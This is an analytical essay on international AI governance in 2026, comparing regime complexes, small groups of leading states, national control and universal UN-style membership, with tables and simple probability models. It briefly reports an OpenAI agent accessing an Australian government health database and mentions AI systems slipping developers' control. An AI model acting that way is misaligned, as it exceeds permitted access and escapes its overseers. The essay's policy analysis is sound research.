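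Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the regime complex by giving its institutions common targets, better ways to share information, formal partnerships and a means of settling conflicts. An expert body would set the common targets. They suggest the OECD as a stopgap because it already produces indicators and comparisons that influence national policy. Some states might ignore a mostly European organisation, so the G20 could commission specific work from the OECD, as it has on international tax. *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Abbott, 2013) proposed similar measures for climate institutions, including support for weak bodies and new ones where gaps exist. Roberts and colleagues give new institutions lower priority because each one could fragment the field further.

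One case against an IAEA for AI rests on three main claims: that AI covers many loosely connected problems, that its inputs lack the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material, and that a central body would need unprecedented powers over private companies. The claim about bottlenecks is the weakest of the three for frontier models, because training them requires large numbers of advanced chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 relies on monitoring those chips. The claim is stronger for bias, fraud and other harms from systems that run on ordinary equipment.

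Others want the same coordination with stronger central leadership. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead.

### The AI institutions of 2026

By December 2026 AI had many institutions for advice, principles and standards but few with power over developers.

| Function | Main institutions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The UN's scientific panel on AI; the International AI Safety Report | Governments may ignore the findings |
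| Agree on principles | OECD; UNESCO | No penalty for failing to apply them |
| Set technical standards | ISO, IEC, IEEE and ITU | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| Track national policies | OECD | Describes policies without reconciling them |
| Collect company reports | The G7's Hiroshima framework | Companies choose whether to report |
| Test advanced models | The network of AI safety institutes | No power over companies |
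| Make binding rules | The EU; the Council of Europe | Cover only the EU market or the states that ratify |
| Inspect and penalise developers worldwide | None | |

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, then opened a policy observatory and published a framework for classifying AI systems before updating the principles in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Its AI Policy Navigator lists policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The Global Partnership on AI is now also part of the OECD's work. The study *Mapping global AI governance* found that the regime is fragmented but "gravitates around" the OECD because of its expertise and influence over norms.

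Four standards bodies work on AI. ISO and IEC write international standards for products and processes, IEEE is an engineers' association, and ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency. Their standards can gain legal force when a law refers to them. Roberts and colleagues worry about this because the companies that supply much of the expertise have the least to gain from strict protections, and campaign groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to take part.

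Government institutes that test advanced AI models have their own network. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They run joint tests in which several institutes evaluate the same models, partly to find out why their results differ. China was not a founding member, and the network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release.

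Brookings (2026), a US research organisation, reviewed the first round of reports under the Hiroshima framework, in which AI developers describe how they manage risks. The flexible format let many kinds of organisation take part, but it made their answers hard to compare, so a reader cannot easily tell which company is more careful.

Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes three tools for understanding how AI governance instruments fit together. The "stack" sorts the instruments from broad declarations at the top, through legislation, to detailed technical standards at the bottom. It grew from 8 layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The "map" plots the same instruments against subjects such as transparency, so users can see where laws exist without technical standards to support them. "Anchors and hooks" traces which instruments build on which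 others.

These tools find gaps and overlaps, which is the first part of the job Marchant and Wallach describe, but nobody has a duty to act on the findings. The growth of the stack also reflects the variety of instruments and doesn't measure how many people obey them. Partnership on AI published an earlier version of the toolkit, *Decoding AI Governance*, jointly with Microsoft, whose products many of the mapped rules would cover.

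The number of forums burdens those with few staff. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) offers a guide for human rights groups deciding where to spend limited time. Governments that lack computing power or technical expertise have the same difficulty, and Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* warns that their participation may become symbolic.

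### When more bodies make failure less likely

Overlapping institutions can catch dangers that any one of them would miss. Suppose five bodies watch for the same danger and each misses it half the time. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). Together they would do better than a single body that misses it 10 percent of the time.

But institutions often fail for the same reason. Let *c* be the probability of a shared problem that makes every body fail, and let *r* be the probability that a body fails when no such problem occurs. The probability that all *n* bodies fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*rⁿ*. In the table, each body's overall failure rate stays at 50 percent, and only the part caused by the shared problem varies.

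| Probability of a shared problem | All five bodies fail | All ten bodies fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 21 percent | 20 percent |

With even a 10 percent chance of a shared problem, the five bodies do slightly worse than the single good one. Adding five more barely helps, because the overall risk cannot fall below *c*.

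AI institutions share many weaknesses. Many of them have the same member governments. For example, Brookings co-hosts regular AI dialogues with officials from seven governments, all founding members of the safety institute network. If those governments lose interest or cut budgets together, several bodies weaken at once. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's, so an oversight in the OECD's could easily pass into the G20's. Safety institutes that rely on companies for access to models could all miss whatever the companies do not show them.

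This complicates Roberts and colleagues' proposal, because common goals and evidence make institutions more consistent but also more likely to make the same mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to share results and definitions while keeping some funding, staff and test methods separate. For instance, the safety institutes could agree on how to report a dangerous capability without all using the same test to detect it.

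### The tasks that networks leave undone

Redundancy helps when only one institution needs to succeed, as when a single institute's warning alerts everyone. But if the developer of a dangerous project can move to whichever country fails to stop it, one lapse is enough for the project to go ahead, as in the unilateralist's curse. If five national regulators each have an independent 90 percent chance of blocking the project, all five will succeed only 59 percent of the time. A network that only exchanges information does not solve this problem.

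Critics can therefore argue that regime complexes do only the easy tasks. States readily share research and discuss principles because they give up little by doing so, but the last row of the AI table, which would matter most in an emergency, is empty. Roberts and colleagues accept that members of a regime complex may shirk or break promises, as governments and companies have done with climate pledges. In the 2011 version of their article, Keohane and Victor also saw little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough to meet goals such as limiting warming to two degrees.

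Their best reply is that a regime complex can contain a strong institution for a narrow task. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set precise timetables for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Many of those chemicals also warm the climate, and Keohane and Victor cite studies finding that the protocol had done much more than Kyoto to reduce warming gases. Countries could similarly adopt a narrow treaty on inspecting the largest AI training runs before they agree on bias, copyright or jobs, and leave everything else to looser arrangements.

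The leading AI powers would still have to accept that treaty, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that persuading them was not getting easier. Raustiala and Victor also point out that the ozone negotiators had no earlier rules on ozone-depleting chemicals to work around, so governments could write precise obligations. AI negotiators have already lost that advantage, and every new AI declaration, standard and forum adds to what the drafters of a demanding AI treaty would have to work around.

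## The case for small groups of leading states, and for national control

Someone has to persuade the leading AI powers no matter how many institutions exist, so supporters of small groups would start with those powers and bring in other states later. Very few governments matter most for advanced AI. According to the first report of the UN's scientific panel, as summarised by Brookings, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. An agreement between the two could in principle cover about 90 percent of that computing power.

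Advocates of national control doubt that either country would sign anything that cost it much, so they would leave binding rules to each government.

### Breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is how many states join it, and its depth is how much it requires of them. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up depth so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Under the agreement's "pledge and review" system, each government sets its own target and reports on its progress. Cihon and colleagues point out that the American membership this concession secured turned out to be temporary.

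A small group of states can sometimes reach agreement when a larger one cannot. The US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate obtained commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, and some scholars credit it with getting around the deadlock in UN talks. But those commitments were not binding, so keeping a group small does not by itself produce strong commitments.

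Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of states grows. If each state independently accepts a given text with probability 0.98, the probability that all *n* states accept is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 67 percent for 20 states and 2 percent for the 193 members of the United Nations. For 193 states to have a 67 percent chance of unanimity, each would have to be 99.8 percent likely to accept, and the easiest way to achieve that is to weaken the text.

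The calculation assumes that states decide independently, but many follow an ally or a regional bloc. If the 193 states decided as ten blocs, the chance of unanimity would be 82 percent. The calculation also leaves out negotiators' ability to rewrite a text after an objection, offer concessions to reluctant states, or let a treaty enter into force without everyone. Finally, it treats all states as equally important, yet twenty governments could agree on strict limits for AI training and achieve almost nothing if neither the United States nor China were among them.

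### How nuclear suppliers work together

Nuclear exports show how a small group of states can make a broad treaty more precise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use to states without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can check the material it handles. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna to agree on a definition and to set common export conditions so that exporters would compete fairly. They became the Zangger Committee and chose to keep its arrangements informal and not legally binding.

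The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1975, after India's first nuclear test, and now has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Its trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, and its dual-use list covers items that also have ordinary industrial uses. Each government applies the lists through its own export law. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China rewrote two sets of regulations to match the guidelines after it joined. The revised regulations require a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, and a "catch-all" rule extends controls to items that are not on the lists.

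Export control groups of this kind also try to prevent members from undercutting one another. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that members share information about their export decisions, so a buyer refused by one cannot simply go to another.

A supplier group works only while its members control the supply. They could control advanced AI chips, because a few countries dominate the supply chain. A trained model is harder to contain, since anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The group could therefore delay an excluded country from developing a new frontier model, but could do little about one that had already leaked there.

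### Market access as the reward for compliance

Trager and colleagues want to use imports as well as exports. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, in four steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
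4. Certified countries may also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but national authorities decide which airlines may fly in. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. A poor audit can therefore cost a country money even though the organization imposes no penalty.

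Under one version of the AI standards, national regulators would license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that same FLOP threshold. A country without the staff to license these activities could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The proposal's most original feature is its method of enforcement. Punishing a violator usually hurts the country that does it, so each government waits for another to act. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to write the trade restrictions into their own law to be certified. A government that wanted to spare a violator would then have to persuade the others to change the rules. But they accept that if one country with a large market left, others could follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none.

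In a simple model, a country gains from joining when *sV* > *c*, where *V* is the value of its AI exports, *s* is the share that certified countries buy, and *c* is the cost of complying. If compliance costs a tenth of export earnings, a country should join once certified markets buy more than a tenth of its exports. Small exporters would soon reach that point. The United States and China have huge home markets, and for them *c* includes any lead over their rival that they would have to give up. Market access is therefore a poor way to recruit the leading powers, though a good way to add other countries once those powers have joined.

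### The small groups of 2026

Governments tried several small arrangements in the year to November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who took part | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | A non-binding declaration on supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| G7 summit at Évian, June 2026 | Seven large economies, with five partner countries in the discussions | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online |
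| US–China summit, September 2026 | Two governments | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies at first | Common testing methods, disclosure and early warnings |

The Évian summit suggests that a group's size is not the only obstacle to deep cooperation. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to meet the leaders, and the talks on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Although the seven governments have similar outlooks, they and the companies left safety reporting voluntary, and the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima reporting framework, which had been updated the month before.

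The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, which, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, brings together countries along a supply chain. Pax Silica aims to keep goods moving among partners, whereas the nuclear group sets safety conditions for buyers. Ten partners joined at its June summit, including Germany and the European Union, and the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. One planned project would speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports.

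The Paris Call, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), comes closest to an agreement on frontier safety. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare than the Hiroshima reports do.

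The declaration gives signatories many ways to avoid firm commitments. Developers support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the safety standards are those that national authorities set or recognise. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

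Its supporters are trying to widen it. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by 23 November, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market, which resembles Trager and colleagues' plan. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so that attempt would test whether they will support a text that began without them.

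### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026, during Xi's state visit. The White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's report still called it artificial intelligence.

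Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Neither government's account mentions limits on training, common safety tests or inspections. The channel might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not show either side how far the other has advanced. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

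Analysts interviewed in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) expected modest steps at most. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who also worked on the certification proposal, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but see AI as central to their competition. Consistent with this, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump had told reporters earlier in the month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

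A two-country agreement has the best chance of covering the most dangerous systems, but it may be hard to reach because it needs the consent of the two governments with the most to lose from restraint.

### Reasons to keep control at home

Opponents of a global regulator see this rivalry as a reason to stop pursuing one. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that many nations would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. A ban would therefore mainly restrain those who obeyed it. He wants the United States to keep talking to other governments about threatening uses of AI while making sure that it has the same capabilities as its adversaries.

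His second argument is that requiring a regulator to approve technologies in advance holds back innovation. He says the public loses products, jobs and the knowledge that comes from trial and error, and few people notice because they never had these benefits. He warns that the lost technologies could include some that would have reduced other dangers. As evidence, he cites historians who think regulation held back nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States. Aviation is an awkward example for a case against international rules, because Trager and colleagues use it to show that countries can accept common safety standards and keep trading.

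Another argument for national control is that it rests on voters' consent. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but they cannot remove the staff of an international regulator. Thierer scorns "grand regulatory schemes enforced by enlightened global bureaucracies" and thinks that enforcing global limits on AI could require mass surveillance. The Paris Agreement gives the argument about consent some support, since the American commitment, made without Senate approval, did not last.

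Thierer accepts that international agreements can help with some malicious uses, and he favours informal norms, professional codes and small groups of governments that fill particular gaps. He disagrees with Trager and colleagues over whether any of these should be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

### The US order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts much of this view into practice. It attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced models raise new national security concerns.

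The order creates a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together which partners receive early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

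Even this much was contentious. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May. Industry representatives had argued that a longer access period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week or nothing. The threshold also depends on cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside it. Brookings notes that the order does not specify what officials should do with their access beyond identifying covered models. The government's own testing centre already had agreements with five leading developers, but the order does not specify how the two arrangements fit together.

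### States left outside

Small groups and national rules share a weakness, because a developer that dislikes the rules may go elsewhere. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares such developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. If one country demands strict tests and another does not, developers gain a commercial advantage by avoiding the tests.

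The risk that developers will relocate depends on what they want to do. A company that trains frontier models needs vast numbers of chips, and judging by the figures on computing power, few countries outside the United States and China could host it soon. Export controls could prevent more countries from becoming able to. Someone who only wants to run or modify an existing model has many more countries to choose from. A small group of states may therefore be able to control training, but it would need help from other countries to control the use of existing models.

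Excluded states may also reject rules they had no part in writing, or join a rival group. In July 2026, 29 countries, slightly more than belong to Pax Silica, signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The two groups have different tasks, and a state could in principle belong to both, but each gives its leading power partners with which to promote its own approach. Trager and colleagues accept that a closed group's standards would have less legitimacy and that other states would be less likely to follow them.

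They offer two replies. One is to apply a minimum standard everywhere and keep stricter rules for states that trust each other. The other is that a small group can make a global agreement more likely, because hesitant governments know the rules will otherwise be made without them. The second is convincing for a country that needs the group's chips or customers, but less so for China, which can offer other countries a group of its own.

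### Harm from abroad

National control also leaves a country exposed to accidents that begin in other countries, where its laws do not apply. Suppose five countries each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a serious international AI accident in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident is 9.6 percent. If one country made its own industry perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to 7.8 percent.

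Computing power is not spread equally among countries, however. If danger were proportional to it, American rules alone could address most of the danger. This is the strongest argument for national control as a way to reduce global risk, but it requires the United States to regulate strictly. Executive Order 14409 takes a voluntary approach instead. Other countries therefore depend on decisions by American companies and a government they do not elect.

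Defenders of national control can answer that a country doesn't need to stop dangerous projects abroad if it can protect itself from them. The order directs agencies to strengthen government computer systems and sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. These measures help against cyberattacks wherever they come from, but they would do much less against an engineered disease or an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

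Matching rivals' capabilities, as Thierer advises, may deter a deliberate attack, but it does not protect against accidents. If every leading country follows this advice, each advance gives the others a reason to hurry, creating the race that international agreements are supposed to slow.

United Nations University's article suggests a middle way called mutual recognition. Countries would keep their own regulators but accept one another's safety certificates if these met common technical standards. Developers would keep auditable records of how they trained and tested each model. Companies would avoid duplicate tests, and smaller countries could rely on work done elsewhere. But each country would depend on the weakest regulator whose certificates it accepted, so someone would have to check the regulators, as the aviation organisation does.

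A country can also set conditions as a buyer. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that her government should be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, as a condition of sale. This would give the government control without requiring a treaty. But it would not stop a model operated from another country from attacking Barbadian targets, and a developer might give up a small market rather than accept the condition. Mottley's demand would be much harder to refuse if many small states made it together.

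## The case for universal membership

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, recounts the episode in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australians have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI. Supporters of universal membership would give every state a place in the body that makes rules for such systems. They think this is fair and expect states to follow rules more readily if they helped write them.

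### A voice for those affected

Political theorists call the argument from fairness the affected-interests principle, under which people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The countries downwind of Chernobyl had a claim of this kind against the Soviet Union. If a technology's accidents can reach any country, the principle seems to give everyone a say.

The principle does not settle how much say each party should have. If everyone affected could block a decision, very few decisions would pass. If influence depends on the size of a party's stake, the United States and China have a strong claim too, because strict limits on AI would cost their companies the most. The principle supports giving Barbados a hearing, but showing that small states should be able to outvote large ones takes a further argument.

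Including every state also does not mean representing every person equally. India has roughly 5,000 times as many people as Barbados, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. A universal body of states represents affected people only as well as their governments do, and many governments do not face free elections.

The practical argument for universal membership is that countries are more likely to comply with rules they helped negotiate. A country's negotiators can warn, before a rule becomes final, that it will not work there. A government that voted for a rule also finds it harder to tell its parliament that foreigners imposed it.

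The record offers only mixed support for the idea that states comply more with rules they helped write. Canada helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and still went far over its emissions limit. China rewrote its nuclear export regulations to match guidelines that other governments had first drafted. Three years after states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, most of them had not worked with UNESCO to apply it. States that help write a rule may also weaken it until it requires little, and high compliance would then not show that taking part helped. Participation probably helps most when a state is willing to comply but a rule written by outsiders would not fit its circumstances. It helps much less when a state has a strong incentive to cheat.

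### A seat, a vote and the capacity to use them

"Inclusion" can mean several things, and a state may have one without the others.

| What a state has | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A seat | Attend, speak and hear what others plan | 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026 |
| A vote | Help decide the outcome | Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly |
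| Capacity | Judge a proposal and carry out the result | Specialists who can test an AI model or respond to a cyberattack |

Member states often don't use their votes. The South Centre, a policy research organisation set up by developing countries, reports that the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

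Capacity is the most unequal of the three. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cites World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. Many governments also cannot test models that companies developed elsewhere. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said at a summit in November that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, as 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

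Local testing would help other countries as well. According to allAfrica (2026), AI models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A laboratory in California is unlikely to find a fault that appears only in Bajan or Hausa. A government that has tested a model in its own language can bring the meeting evidence that nobody else has.

Equal votes can also hide unequal power. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, but together they have about 1 percent of the votes in the General Assembly. The other 191 members could pass any resolution on AI training without changing what either country does.

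### The UN's dialogue on AI

UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, to create a universal forum on AI. The General Assembly set the forum's terms in August 2025, and the Assembly's president opened it as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance the following month, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The Dialogue hosts discussions but has no power to make rules.

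The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 members could attend, and the United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

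UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because UNESCO's members had adopted their recommendation in 2021 and 92 countries had signed a declaration on AI in New Delhi by March 2026. His figure makes more sense if he meant a narrower set of forums, such as the G7 and the earlier AI summits, from which most countries had been absent.

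Wider membership also changed the agenda. Six months of consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

Capacity-building overlaps with preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, since a government needs trained testers before it can enforce a safety rule. People who fear such a catastrophe may still see capacity-building as a reason to keep the most urgent work out of a universal body. Capacity-building can also be part of a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with poorer countries accepting limits on AI in return for help. The risk is that rich countries fund training courses but the limits are never put in place.

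The Geneva session ended without a binding agreement. In September its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in which they saw agreement emerging in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes among these the views that AI has both promise and wide-ranging effects, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit. Few governments would dispute either point, and neither commits them to anything.

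The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), its co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priorities for international governance. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

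Other meetings in 2026 tried to involve countries outside the advanced economies. The AI summit in New Delhi in February was the first in its series to be held in the Global South. The South Centre argues that the growing number of high-level AI events had sidelined many developing countries' priorities, and it praises the New Delhi summit for focusing on access to AI, skills and development.

Broad agreement required a soft text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft from nine days before the summit's final day. The draft uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. On security, its drafters pointed to industry-led measures and policies that "enable innovation". The South Centre calls the adopted declaration's language aspirational. AI companies made two separate commitments at the summit, to study how people use AI and to strengthen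 tests across languages and cultures. They were to report their progress through channels such as the G7's voluntary Hiroshima framework.

In September, Finland and Norway published a much firmer text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the start, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. They asked for

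- companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with access for independent evaluators
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold

By 20 November, 32 states had signed. The United States and China were not among the original signatories. Most signatories were therefore asking for limits that would fall mainly on companies in other countries, which made the text easier to sign.

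Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes and campaign groups took part. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and they left military uses of AI off the agenda. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

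Guterres asked UN members for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that need it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted members to develop it within a year. Three days earlier, his envoy Gill had described a more modest aim: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would draw on the framework to build their own safety institutions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

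Headlines about these meetings can make proposals look like decisions.

| Occasion | What participants adopted or endorsed | What remained a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | A UN dialogue and a scientific panel | |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration built on voluntary initiatives | A global fund for AI capacity |
| Geneva, July 2026 | No binding text; the co-chairs wrote a summary | Common understandings on priorities, for the 2027 session |
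| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | A statement of what the signatories want | Mandatory testing and a new international institution |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | A call to invest in the Global South's capacity | A risk management framework with independent oversight |

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the UN by building a permanent organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

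The first signatories of the WAICO agreement included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Cuba and Serbia. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported in November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. China's foreign ministry was still speaking of preparations to set up the organisation.

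Xinhua's account of the agreement gives no voting rules. If each member had one vote and the majority decided, the other members could overrule China. If decisions required consensus, China could veto them, but so could every other member. Even under equal voting, a host country that provides most of the money and staff can decide much of what an organisation does day to day.

Observers disagree about what China wants from WAICO. Chinese officials present it as a way to help developing countries build their own AI capacity and share in the benefits of AI. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an organisation open to all sovereign states with American export controls on chips. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes the plan as a bid to challenge American influence over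 AI rules. Some participants in a Brookings discussion in July dismissed it as "more of an optics exercise" without clear commitments. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined.

The remark about Africa needs correcting. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African countries among the first 29 signatories, about a third of the total but less than a fifth of the continent's states. The other readings are compatible, since China can gain influence by offering other countries something they want, as the United States has done with its alliances and aid. The case for seeing WAICO as a shared institution will be stronger if it delivers computing power and training on equal terms and if China sometimes accepts decisions it opposed.

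WAICO is open to every state but not yet universal, since its 38 founders make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. Not all of them see joining as taking a side. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, joined the American-led Pax Silica and endorsed the Finnish–Norwegian call, all within four months. A middle-sized state has good reason to take part in every forum while it waits to see which offers the most.

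### Do universal forums only produce vague texts?

The Center on International Cooperation supports the UN dialogue but concedes that the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes it harder to agree on substance. States may settle for whatever the most reluctant among them will accept. The 2026 texts fit this pattern, since the declaration with 92 signatories asked for much less than the call with 32.

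A weak rule that applies everywhere can do more good than a strict rule that applies in a few places. Suppose a strict rule removes 80 percent of a danger in the countries that adopt it, and those countries account for a share *s* of the danger worldwide. The strict rule then removes 0.8*s* of the total. A universal rule does better if it removes more than that fraction of the danger in every country.

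| Share of the danger in the small group | Reduction from the strict rule | What a universal rule must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 72 percent | 72 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 16 percent | 16 percent |

The first row roughly fits the training of frontier models, if danger follows computing power and both the United States and China join the small group. In that case, a vague universal text would reduce the danger less than the group's strict rule. The last row is closer to fraud or the misuse of models that anyone can download, where even modest rules in every country would do more than a strict rule in a few. The calculation assumes that the danger stays where it is. If developers or criminals can move to countries outside the small group, the strict rule removes less of the danger, and universal membership becomes more attractive.

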